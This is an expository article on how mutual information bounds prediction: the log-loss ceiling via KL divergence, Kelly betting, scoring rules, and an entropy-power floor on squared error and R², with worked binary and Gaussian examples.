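# How mutual information limits prediction: the ceiling on log-likelihood and the floor on squared error

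## What do entropy, mutual information and log loss measure?

Mutual information measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. It is zero when they are independent, and it grows as either one becomes a better predictor of the other. In machine learning, a learner receives an input X, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, and has to predict a target Y, such as the animal in the photograph or the next word. The mutual information between X and Y limits how well any learner can predict Y on average, whatever its size or training.

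How mutual information limits prediction depends on the kind of prediction. Some learners assign a probability to every possible value of Y and are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the value that occurred. For these learners, mutual information is exactly the amount by which using the input can raise the best possible average score. Other learners predict a single number and are scored by squared error. In that case, mutual information sets a floor on the average squared error, though the error may stay well above it.

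Both limits describe how well the best possible predictor could do if it had the joint distribution of X and Y and unlimited computing time. The joint distribution is the complete table of how often each input occurs together with each target, so a predictor that has it would gain nothing from more data. Real learners have only a finite sample and finite computing power, so they usually do worse, but the ideal predictor's performance is the standard to compare them with.

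Most of these quantities date from 1948, when Claude Shannon worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* how many binary digits it takes to send a message over a telegraph or telephone line. Code length is still the most concrete way to interpret them.

### Log loss and entropy

Take a learner that puts probability q(y) on each possible value y of the target. When the value y occurs, its log loss is

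log loss = −log q(y).

The unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. When an event happens, the log loss is 0.152 bits if the forecast was 90%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 3.32 bits if it was 10%. The loss is infinite if the forecast was zero, so a learner that ever assigns zero probability to a possible event has an infinite expected loss.

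Log loss uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. The total log loss over a thousand independent cases is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to all thousand outcomes together. Statisticians call that logarithm the log-likelihood, so fitting a model by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising its average log loss on the data (*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, 2017).

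Now let the learner have no input at all, but the correct overall probabilities p(y). Its expected log loss is the entropy of Y:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log(1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over all values y. Some authors call log(1/p(y)) the surprise of the outcome y, which makes entropy the average surprise. It is zero when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log n. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that nearly always lands the same way has an entropy close to 0.

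Shannon's code turns this into a count of binary digits. He gave an outcome of probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) digits, rounded up to a whole number, so that common outcomes get short codewords and rare ones long codewords. His own example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, and none of them is the beginning of another, so a receiver can cut the stream of digits back into letters without any separators. The average length is

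½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits per letter,

which is also the entropy in bits. No code of this kind (a prefix code) can have a shorter average length than the entropy, a fact that *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) takes as a starting point for compressing data with neural networks.

Rounding up wastes up to one digit per codeword when the probabilities are not powers of ½. Coding many outcomes together makes the waste negligible. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) puts it at no more than one bit for a whole data set. For discrete targets, the total log loss in bits is therefore almost exactly the size of a file that encodes them. If a classifier's total log loss on a set of labels is 10,000 bits, a sender can transmit those labels in at most 10,001 binary digits to a receiver, provided both have the inputs and the classifier.

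### The cost of a wrong forecast

Learners seldom have the correct probabilities. If outcomes follow p and the learner forecasts q, its expected log loss is the cross-entropy, Σ p(y) log(1/q(y)). The excess of the cross-entropy over the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

In terms of code length, the divergence is the number of extra digits per outcome that a sender uses when the code is built for q but the messages follow p. A sender who wrongly believed A, B, C and D equally likely would use two digits for each letter. The cross-entropy would then be 2 bits per letter and the entropy still 1.75, so the divergence would be 0.25.

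A wrong forecast can never be cheaper on average than the right one. The proof takes two lines and uses Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the average of the logs is at most the log of the average, because the curve bends downwards. With the sums running over the outcomes for which p(y) is above zero,

−D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ log Σ p(y) · q(y)/p(y)

= log Σ q(y) ≤ log 1 = 0.

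So D(p‖q) is at least zero. It equals zero only when q(y)/p(y) is the same for every outcome, which makes q and p identical. Almost all the later results about limits on log loss depend on this inequality.

The divergence between two distributions depends on which one is true, so it is not a distance. A forecaster who expects a fair coin but gets one that always lands heads loses 1 bit per toss. If the forecaster instead expects only heads and the coin is fair, the loss becomes infinite at the first tail.

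### What the input adds

Once the learner has the input x, the relevant probabilities are the conditional ones, p(y|x). Each x leaves some uncertainty about Y, and the conditional entropy is the average of that uncertainty over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log(1/p(y|x)).

It is the average code length per target when sender and receiver both hold X and both know the conditional probabilities. Mutual information is the saving:

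I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Subtracting one sum from the other, and using p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x), gives a second formula for the same quantity:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ).

This is a KL divergence, with the true joint distribution in the numerator and the joint distribution X and Y would have if they were independent in the denominator. By the inequality just proved, mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Swapping X and Y leaves it unchanged, so a weather report has as much information about the weather as the weather has about the report. For discrete Y, it also cannot exceed H(Y), because H(Y|X) is never negative.

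Shannon concluded that, on average, knowing x never raises the uncertainty about y, but a single observation can raise it. Suppose a lamp lights when at least one of two switches is on, and each switch is independently on half the time. The lamp is lit three quarters of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Seeing that the first switch is on removes all uncertainty, because the lamp must be lit. Seeing that it is off raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, because the lamp is then equally likely to be lit or unlit. The average uncertainty over the two cases is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between the first switch and the lamp is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

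### A binary target and an unreliable report

This report uses two examples throughout. In the first, the target Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input X is a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time, at random. This setup is called the binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it with the example of a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten.

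Without the report, the two values of Y are equally likely, so H(Y) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

For the conditional entropy, imagine 1,000 cases. Y is 1 in 500 of them, and the report reads 1 in 450 of those. Y is 0 in the other 500, and the report wrongly reads 1 in 50 of those. The report therefore reads 1 in 500 cases, and in 450 of them, or 90%, it is right. The same holds when it reads 0. Whatever the report, then, Y has one value with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1:

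H(Y|X) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The mutual information is the difference, I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats.

A report with 90% accuracy delivers barely half of the available information because the recipient does not know when it is wrong. Shannon illustrated the same effect with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. Subtracting the ten errors would suggest a rate of 990 bits a second, but the true rate is 919, because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong and is left with 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit. If the line were so noisy that its output had no relation to its input, half the digits would still be right by luck. Subtracting the errors would then suggest a rate of 500 bits a second, although the line would transmit no information.

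### Continuous targets

When Y is a temperature or a price, probabilities give way to densities and sums to integrals. The counterpart of entropy is differential entropy,

h(Y) = ∫ p(y) log(1/p(y)) dy,

and h(Y|X) follows from it in the same way as before. It needs more care than its discrete cousin. A density is a probability per unit of length, and it can be greater than 1, in which case its log loss is negative. So differential entropy can be negative too. For a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length a, it is log a. A position spread evenly over half a metre has a differential entropy of log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit.

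Differential entropy also changes with the units. In centimetres, the same position covers an interval of length 50, so its differential entropy is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. Multiplying Y by a constant c adds log|c| to h(Y). A log loss for a continuous target therefore means little on its own. A learner with a log loss of −1 on lengths in metres may be worse than one with a log loss of 5 on the same lengths in centimetres.

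Differential entropy is still related to code length. Nobody can send a real number to infinite precision, but rounding Y to k binary places makes it discrete. If the rounding is fine and the density is reasonably smooth, the entropy of the rounded value is close to h(Y) + k bits. For example, a position distributed uniformly over half a metre has h(Y) = −1 bit, measured in metres. Rounding it to ten binary places puts it in one of 512 equally likely cells, which takes −1 + 10 = 9 bits to encode.

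Mutual information does not have these problems. It is the difference h(Y) − h(Y|X), and the term log|c| appears in both parts and cancels, as do the k bits of rounding. Mutual information is also unchanged by any smooth one-to-one relabelling of Y, such as taking the logarithm of a price, because the relabelling multiplies the densities p(x,y) and p(y) by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Shannon relied on this when he extended his theory to continuous signals, where the transmission rates did not depend on the choice of coordinates even though the entropies did. KL divergence has the same invariance because it too contains only a ratio of densities, as the general formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Kullback–Leibler information* shows.

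### A Gaussian target in Gaussian noise

In the second standing example the target Y has a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². The input is X = Y + N, where N is Gaussian noise, independent of Y and also with mean zero. Write ρ for the correlation between X and Y. Its square is the share of the variance of X that comes from Y:

ρ² = σ² / (σ² + variance of N).

The calculation needs the differential entropy of a Gaussian. Minus the natural logarithm of its density at y is ½ ln(2πσ²) + y²/(2σ²). The average of y² is σ², so the second term averages to ½, and

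h(Y) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats.

The next step is to find what X leaves open about Y. Split Y into ρ²X and a remainder, Y − ρ²X. The remainder has zero correlation with X, and for jointly Gaussian quantities zero correlation implies independence. Knowing X therefore settles the first part and gives no help with the second, whose variance works out at σ²(1 − ρ²). Given X, the target is still Gaussian, only narrower:

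h(Y|X) = ½ ln(2πeσ²(1 − ρ²)).

In the difference between the two entropies everything cancels except the factor 1 − ρ²:

I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats.

For example, if Y has variance 1 and the noise N has variance ⅓, then ρ² = 1/(4/3) = 0.75. The remainder is Y − 0.75X = 0.25Y − 0.75N, and its variance is 0.0625 + 0.5625/3 = 0.25, which agrees with the formula. The entropies are h(Y) = 1.419 nats and h(Y|X) = 0.726 nats, and the mutual information is 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit. If Y were measured in a unit ten times as large, both entropies would drop by 2.303 nats, to −0.884 and −1.577, but the mutual information would still be 0.693 nats.

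As the noise shrinks towards zero, ρ² approaches 1 and the mutual information grows without limit, because an exact reading of a real number determines infinitely many of its digits. In the binary example, the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit, even if the report is never wrong, because a fair binary target has only 1 bit of entropy.

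## Why can no learner beat the conditional entropy, and why is its shortfall a KL divergence?

For each input x, a learner produces a forecast q(y|x), one probability for every possible value y of the target. The true conditional probabilities are p(y|x), which the learner usually does not know. Averaged over all inputs and targets, its expected log loss is

L(q) = Σ p(x,y) log(1/q(y|x)).

To see how small this can get, multiply and divide by the true probability inside the logarithm:

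1/q(y|x) = 1/p(y|x) × p(y|x)/q(y|x).

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

L(q) = Σ p(x,y) log(1/p(y|x)) + Σ p(x,y) log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)).

The left-hand sum is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), and q does not appear in it. In the right-hand sum, write p(x,y) as p(x)p(y|x) and group the terms by input:

Σₓ p(x) [ Σ_y p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) ].

The square brackets hold the KL divergence between the truth and the forecast for one particular input, and the outer sum averages it over inputs. With E for that average,

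expected log loss = H(Y|X) + E[ D(p(Y|X)‖q(Y|X)) ].

KL divergences are never negative, so their average can't be negative either. Therefore, no learner can have an expected log loss below H(Y|X). A learner reaches that floor only if its forecast equals p(y|x) for every input that can occur.

The learner can influence only the divergence. A larger model or a longer training run may bring q closer to p, but H(Y|X) depends only on the inputs and targets, so lowering it requires a better input.

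### The largest possible gain

Log-likelihood is log loss with the sign reversed, so the best expected log-likelihood per case is −H(Y|X). Since I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), this ceiling can also be written as

−H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − H(Y).

The marginal predictor, which gives the overall distribution p(y) whatever the input, has an expected log loss of H(Y). The gain of any other learner over it is

H(Y) − L(q) = I(X;Y) − E[ D(p(Y|X)‖q(Y|X)) ].

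The largest possible gain is therefore I(X;Y). The marginal predictor has a gain of zero, so its average divergence from the truth equals I(X;Y).

Climate scientists reached the same quantity by comparing forecasts. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, compare a forecast distribution, which takes account of current observations, with a climatological distribution, which does not. If the two are the same, the observations don't improve the forecast. In 2004, DelSole had proposed measuring average predictability by the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over observations. This average is the mutual information. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, credits DelSole with the identity and restates it for forecasting in general.

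Catt also defines an exploitation ratio, the gain a method achieves divided by the gain available. It is 1 for a perfect learner, 0 for one that matches the marginal predictor, and negative for one that does worse.

In the binary example, the report is right 90% of the time, H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. Suppose a learner trusts the report too little and puts only 80% on the reported value. Its expected log loss is

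0.9 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.290 + 0.232 = 0.522 bits,

of which 0.053 bits is the KL gap. The table compares it with learners that put other probabilities on the reported value.

| Probability on the reported value | Expected log loss (bits) | KL gap (bits) | Gain over the marginal predictor (bits) | Exploitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.053 | 0.478 | 0.90 |
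| 90% | 0.469 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 0.323 | 0.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.529 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

The learners in the last four rows all assign the most probability to the reported value, so all four are right 90% of the time. But the learner that assigns it 99.9% gains almost nothing from the report, because its very large losses on a few errors nearly cancel its small gains on the other cases.

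None of these four learners has lost any information, since anyone who sees the forecast can tell what the report was. Their shortfall is entirely miscalibration, a mismatch between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Forecast evaluators often measure lost information and miscalibration separately. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes a split of the expected score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. For the learner at 80%, uncertainty is 1 bit, discrimination is 0.531 bits and miscalibration is 0.053 bits, so the expected score is 1 − 0.531 + 0.053 = 0.522 bits. A user who noticed that this learner's 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time could eliminate the shortfall by correcting them to 90%.

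### What counts as a learner

The derivation does not depend on how q was produced. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) treats a learning algorithm as any rule that turns the data observed so far into a predictive distribution. Once training ends, the model gives a fixed set of conditional probabilities, whatever its size, and the identity holds for them. The floor therefore applies to each trained model, not just to the average over many training runs.

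A random seed only selects one table of probabilities among many, and an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several models, is also such a table. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged forecast is never more than the average of the members' log losses. For example, an ensemble of the learners at 80% and 99% puts 89.5% on the reported value and has an expected log loss of 0.4692 bits, compared with an average of 0.600 for its members. This is still above the floor of 0.4690 bits.

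The proof requires that, given the input x, the test target be independent of everything else that shaped the forecast, including the training data and the random seed. Training data normally meet this condition because they help the learner estimate p but contain nothing about how this particular test case turned out. A finite amount of data still leaves some divergence between the forecast and p.

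The condition also means that X must include everything the learner can use at the time of the forecast. A weather model given both yesterday's and today's temperatures has a different X from one given only today's, and so a different ceiling. DelSole and Tippett give the example of hurricanes over the ocean. Before satellites, many of them went unobserved, and their landfall was hard to predict. Satellite data raised the ceiling by adding to X.

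The ceiling depends just as much on the target. Catt computes it for a simulated monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, where the forecaster sees only the current month's value. The largest possible gain is 0.14 nats for the next month, about 0.0004 nats six months ahead and 0.49 nats twelve months ahead. At six months, no method using only this input can do noticeably better than the marginal predictor.

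### When answers leak into training

Suppose that the training data did contain something about the test targets. Call it W. The learner's real input is then the pair (X, W), and its floor drops to H(Y|X,W). The ceiling on its gain rises to

I(X;Y) + I(W;Y|X),

where I(W;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,W) is the conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from seeing W when X is already known.

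Suppose each case in the binary example has a serial number, and 20% of the test cases were accidentally included in the training set with their answers. A learner that memorised them has no uncertainty about those cases and the usual 0.469 bits about each of the others. Its floor is 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.375 bits, so its largest possible gain is 0.625 bits. Someone unaware of the leak would calculate an exploitation ratio of 1.18 from that gain, which is impossible without leakage. If all the answers had leaked, the floor would be zero and the largest possible gain would be all of H(Y), which is 1 bit.

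Test targets can also leak through model selection, which is less obvious than a copied answer. If a researcher tries a hundred models on the same test set and publishes the best score, the choice of model depends on the test targets, so the published score is a biased estimate of that model's expected loss. Scoring the chosen model on a fresh test set would remove this bias.

### Lucky test sets

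The floor applies to expected log loss, but the average log loss on a finite test set can fall below H(Y|X) by chance.

Take the perfect learner in the binary example, which puts 90% on the reported value. Its log loss is 0.152 bits when the report is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong. The standard deviation per case is

√(0.9 × 0.1) × (3.322 − 0.152) = 0.951 bits.

For 1,000 independent cases, the standard error of the average log loss is 0.951/√1000, or about 0.03 bits. A typical test set of this size has about 100 wrong reports. If it has only 90, the learner's average log loss is 0.437 bits, which is below the floor of 0.469. About one test set in six has 90 or fewer wrong reports.

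A learner with the wrong probabilities can even beat one with the right probabilities on such a test set. If 90 of 1,000 reports were wrong, a learner that put 91% on the reported value would have an average log loss of 0.4365 bits, compared with 0.4373 for the perfect learner.

Larger test sets make such accidents smaller. With 100,000 cases the standard error is 0.003 bits, and a score 0.03 bits below the floor would point to a leak or a wrong value for the floor. Comparing two learners takes far fewer cases, because both are tested on the same wrong reports and much of the random error cancels. On 1,000 cases, the difference between the learners at 80% and 90% has a standard error of 0.011 bits, so their gap of 0.053 bits would usually be clear.

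### Continuous targets

The same derivation works for continuous targets, with densities in place of probabilities and h(Y|X) in place of H(Y|X), as long as these quantities are finite. But the ceiling on log-likelihood now depends on the units of Y.

In the Gaussian example, Y has variance 1 and the noise has variance ⅓, so h(Y) is 1.419 nats and h(Y|X) is 0.726 nats. Suppose a learner takes the input at face value. It forecasts a Gaussian centred on X with variance ⅓, the variance of the noise. It is right about how noisy the input is, but it ignores the fact that Y itself tends to be close to zero. The correct forecast is centred on 0.75X and has variance 0.25. The naive learner's expected log loss is

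½ ln(2π/3) + ½ = 0.870 nats,

so its KL gap is 0.144 nats and its gain over the marginal predictor is 0.549 nats out of a possible 0.693.

Measuring Y in a unit ten times as large lowers every log loss, and every entropy, by 2.303 nats. The best possible log-likelihood rises from −0.726 to +1.577 nats, though the predictions are no better. The naive learner's KL gap and its gain stay the same, because each is a difference between two log losses that shift by the same amount.

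DelSole and Tippett argue that any reasonable measure of predictability should stay the same under every invertible transformation of Y, including nonlinear ones. The gain over the marginal predictor meets this requirement if both forecasts are transformed along with Y.

### Betting with a private wire

So far we have defined the score as a logarithm. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found a setting where the logarithm arises without being assumed and mutual information is a rate of profit.

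Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the messages were always correct, the gambler could double his capital every game by staking all of it. If 10% of the messages are wrong, staking everything still gives the largest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per game. But one wrong message ruins him, so he has only a 35% chance of having any money left after ten games.

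Suppose instead that he stakes a fraction f of his capital on the reported winner each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many games, the average growth of the base-2 logarithm of his capital approaches

G = 0.9 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.1 × log₂(1 − f).

G is largest at f = 0.8, where it equals 0.531 bits per game, which is the mutual information between the wire and the result. His capital then grows by an average factor of 2^0.531, or 1.445, per game.

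The general proof uses the loss identity. Let the gambler divide his whole capital among the outcomes and put the share a(y|x) on outcome y after message x. At fair odds, a winning dollar on outcome y returns 1/p(y) dollars, so his capital is multiplied by a(y|x)/p(y). The growth rate is

G = Σ p(x,y) log(a(y|x)/p(y)) = H(Y) − Σ p(x,y) log(1/a(y|x)).

The last sum is the expected log loss of a learner whose forecasts are the betting shares, so the growth rate equals that learner's gain over the marginal predictor. The rate is largest when the shares equal the true conditional probabilities, and any other division lowers it by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the shares. In the baseball example, the best division is 90% on the reported winner and 10% on the other team. At even money the smaller bet cancels part of the larger one, which leaves a net stake of 80%, the same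 as before. A gambler's money would grow at 0.478 bits per game if he divided it 80 to 20, and would barely grow if he divided it 99.9 to 0.1.

The result also holds when the odds are unfair. Suppose the teams are still evenly matched, but the bookmaker returns 3 dollars per dollar on the home team and 1.5 on the visitors. Without the wire, the gambler's best growth rate is 0.085 bits per game, which he gets by dividing his money equally and profiting from the bookmaker's error. With the wire it is 0.616 bits, so the wire again adds 0.531. Kelly proved that when the bookmaker keeps no share of the stakes, the wire always adds I(X;Y), and the gambler does best by ignoring the posted odds when dividing his money. If the bookmaker does keep a share, the best strategy depends on the odds and the formula is more complicated.

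Kelly used the logarithm because reinvested winnings multiply. The logarithm of capital is therefore a sum over games, so the law of large numbers applies to it, whatever value the gambler attaches to money. This reason fails if the gambler cannot reinvest his winnings. In Kelly's example, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and mutual information no longer determines his profit.

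*Analogy between gambling and measurement-based work extraction* (Vinkler, Permuter and Merhav, 2014) compares Kelly's gambler with an engine that uses measurements to extract work from a single heat bath. Mutual information can also set the maximum work the engine extracts.

### Why the equality holds only for log loss

Other scores besides log loss have a floor and a shortfall. A score is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) states that the shortfall of every differentiable, strictly proper score is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For log loss, this is the KL divergence. The floor is the score's entropy, the expected loss of the true forecast. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists the entropy and divergence for several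 scores. For squared error, the entropy is the variance and the divergence is the squared difference between two means.

The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. *On Experiments* (2025) starts from a general formula for how much an observation reduces the best achievable loss. Using log loss in this formula gives mutual information, and using another loss gives a different quantity. The Brier score of a binary forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. In the binary example, the marginal predictor has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the perfect learner 0.09, so the report reduces the best expected score by 0.16. The learner at 80% scores 0.10 and achieves 94% of the available gain, compared with 90% under log loss.

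*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) proved that one requirement singles out log loss when the target has at least three possible values. The requirement is that the benefit of an input must not increase when someone merges target values that the input does not help distinguish.

Suppose half of all days are dry, a quarter have rain and a quarter have snow. The input always reveals whether a day is wet or dry, but nothing about whether a wet day brings rain or snow. Under log loss, the input lowers the best expected loss from 1.5 bits to 0.5 bits, a benefit of 1 bit. If rain and snow are merged into "wet", it lowers the loss from 1 bit to zero, so the benefit is still 1 bit. Under the Brier score for several outcomes, which is half the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, the same merger raises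 the benefit from 0.1875 to 0.25, even though the input doesn't help distinguish rain from snow.

Jiao and colleagues showed that only mutual information, up to a constant factor, avoids such increases for every joint distribution. For binary targets the requirement is much weaker, and many other losses satisfy it, including the Brier score, so their theorem gives no reason to prefer log loss for a yes-or-no question. It also doesn't show that log loss is the right measure of practical value, because a distinction's consequences for a user may be quite different from its effect on log loss.

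For other losses, mutual information can still limit the gain without equaling it. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. It implies that for a binary target, the gain in Brier score is at most half the mutual information in nats. In the binary example, the limit is 0.368/2 = 0.184, and the actual gain is 0.16.

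## How does mutual information put a floor under squared error?

When a learner predicts a single number f(x) for each input x, such as tomorrow's temperature, its mean squared error is the average of (Y − f(X))², where Y is the actual value. The proof that mutual information sets a lower bound on this error uses three facts: the conditional mean minimizes mean squared error, a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance, and the logarithm is concave.

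### The best single number

For a given input x, let m(x) be the conditional mean of Y. The learner's error is the sum of Y − m(x) and m(x) − f(x). The first part averages to zero and the second does not depend on Y, so their product also averages to zero. Squaring the sum and averaging over all cases therefore leaves

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and predicting m(x) makes it zero. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) is therefore the average conditional variance of Y.

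In the Gaussian example, with a target variance of 1 and a noise variance of ⅓, the conditional mean is 0.75x and the MMSE is 0.25. A learner that predicts x itself has a mean squared error of 0.333, which exceeds the MMSE by the average of (0.25X)², or 0.083.

### From variance to entropy

Let p be any density with variance v, and let g be the Gaussian density with the same mean and variance. If outcomes follow p and a learner forecasts g, its expected log loss is

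½ ln(2πv) + ½ = ½ ln(2πev),

because the log loss of a Gaussian forecast depends on the outcome only through its squared distance from the mean. No forecast can have a lower expected log loss than the entropy of p, so

h(p) ≤ ½ ln(2πev),

with equality only if p is Gaussian.

This inequality holds for the conditional density of Y at each input x. Averaging it over the inputs gives

h(Y|X) ≤ E[½ ln(2πe Var(Y|X))].

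Jensen's inequality then gives

h(Y|X) ≤ ½ ln(2πe E[Var(Y|X)]) = ½ ln(2πe MMSE).

Solving for the MMSE gives the floor, with entropies in nats:

MMSE ≥ exp(2h(Y|X)) / (2πe).

Prasad (2010), in *Certain Relations between Mutual Information and Fidelity of Statistical Estimation*, proves the bound by these steps. Since h(Y|X) = h(Y) − I(X;Y), it is also

MMSE ≥ N(Y) exp(−2I(X;Y)),

where N(Y) = exp(2h(Y))/(2πe) is the entropy power of Y, the variance of a Gaussian with the same differential entropy as Y. It is never larger than Var(Y), and it equals Var(Y) only for a Gaussian. The bound needs a target with a density and a finite variance. Changing the units of Y multiplies both sides by the same factor.

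### What raises the error above the floor

The MMSE equals the floor only if both inequalities in the proof are equalities. This requires the conditional density of Y to be Gaussian with the same variance for every input. The Gaussian example meets both conditions. Its h(Y|X) is 0.726 nats, so the floor is exp(1.452)/17.08 = 0.25, which equals the MMSE.

Fang, Skoglund and colleagues (2019), in *Generic Variance Bounds on Estimation and Prediction Errors in Time Series Analysis*, use a different proof that applies directly to any predictor. Write ε for the error Y − f(X). Once x is known, subtracting f(x) only shifts the density of Y, which leaves its entropy unchanged. So

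h(Y|X) = h(ε|X) = h(ε) − I(ε;X).

The entropy of the error, in turn, falls short of ½ ln(2πe E[ε²]) by the KL divergence between the error's distribution and g, the Gaussian with mean zero and variance E[ε²]. Putting the two together gives an exact formula:

E[ε²] = exp(2h(Y|X))/(2πe) × exp(2I(ε;X) + 2D(ε‖g)).

A predictor therefore reaches the floor only if its error is Gaussian and independent of the input. The learner that predicts x itself has an error equal to the noise with its sign reversed. This error is Gaussian, so D(ε‖g) is zero, but it is correlated with X, and I(ε;X) is 0.144 nats. The learner's squared error is therefore exp(2 × 0.144) = 1.33 times the floor, or 0.333. Its KL gap under log loss was also 0.144 nats.

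The MMSE itself is above the floor if the conditional variance differs between inputs. For example, Y could be a coin's probability of heads, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X the results of n tosses. For large n, *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation* (2016) gives the mutual information as about ½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits. The differential entropy of Y is zero, so N(Y) is 1/17.08 and the floor is about 0.135/n. The MMSE is 1/(6(n + 2)), or about 0.167/n.

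The difference comes from the Jensen step. We can estimate the bias of a heavily biased coin more precisely than that of a fair one, with a conditional variance of roughly y(1 − y)/n. The true error is the arithmetic mean of these variances, and the floor is their geometric mean, which is smaller. Here the floor is 81% of the true error, but it can be a tiny fraction for other inputs.

Fang and colleagues apply the bound to time series, where X is the past and Y is the next value. The best predictor reaches the floor only if its errors are Gaussian and independent of the past. For a stationary Gaussian series, the long-run limit of the floor agrees with the older Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. This formula gives the smallest one-step error as the geometric mean of the power spectrum, which describes how the variance of the series is spread over frequencies.

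### Targets with several dimensions

A target may have several coordinates, such as the position of an object or the pixels of an image. The errors then have a covariance matrix, with the mean squared error of each coordinate on the diagonal and the average products of errors elsewhere. For d coordinates, Fang and colleagues prove that

determinant of the error covariance ≥ exp(2h(Y|X)) / (2πe)^d.

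If the errors are uncorrelated, the determinant is the product of the d mean squared errors. The average error per coordinate is always at least the d-th root of the determinant, because an arithmetic mean is at least a geometric mean. This gives a second, weaker bound:

average squared error per coordinate ≥ [exp(2h(Y)/d) / (2πe)] × exp(−2I(X;Y)/d).

The exponent contains I/d because the information is divided among the d coordinates. For ten independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, one bit of mutual information can reduce the average error to 0.871 at best, when it is spread evenly over the coordinates. If the bit is all about one coordinate, that coordinate's error can fall to 0.25, but the other nine stay at 1 and the average is 0.925. The determinant equals its floor of 0.25 in both cases.

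### A ceiling on R²

Statisticians often quote squared error as R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/Var(Y).

A floor under the error is a ceiling on R². For any target with a density,

R² ≤ 1 − [N(Y)/Var(Y)] × exp(−2I(X;Y)).

The ratio N(Y)/Var(Y) depends only on the shape of the target's distribution. For a Gaussian target it is 1, so the ceiling on R² is 1 − exp(−2I), which is reached if X and Y are jointly Gaussian. For a uniform target on an interval of length a, the entropy power is a²/(2πe) and the variance is a²/12, so the ratio is 12/17.08 = 0.703. For an exponential distribution, which is far from Gaussian, it is 0.433.

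| Mutual information (bits) | Mutual information (nats) | Least share of variance left, Gaussian target | Ceiling on R², Gaussian target | Ceiling on R², uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.297 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.871 | 0.129 | 0.388 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| 3 | 2.079 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.989 |

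With one bit of information about a Gaussian target, at least a quarter of the variance remains. Each further bit divides the floor by four, which halves the smallest possible root mean squared error.

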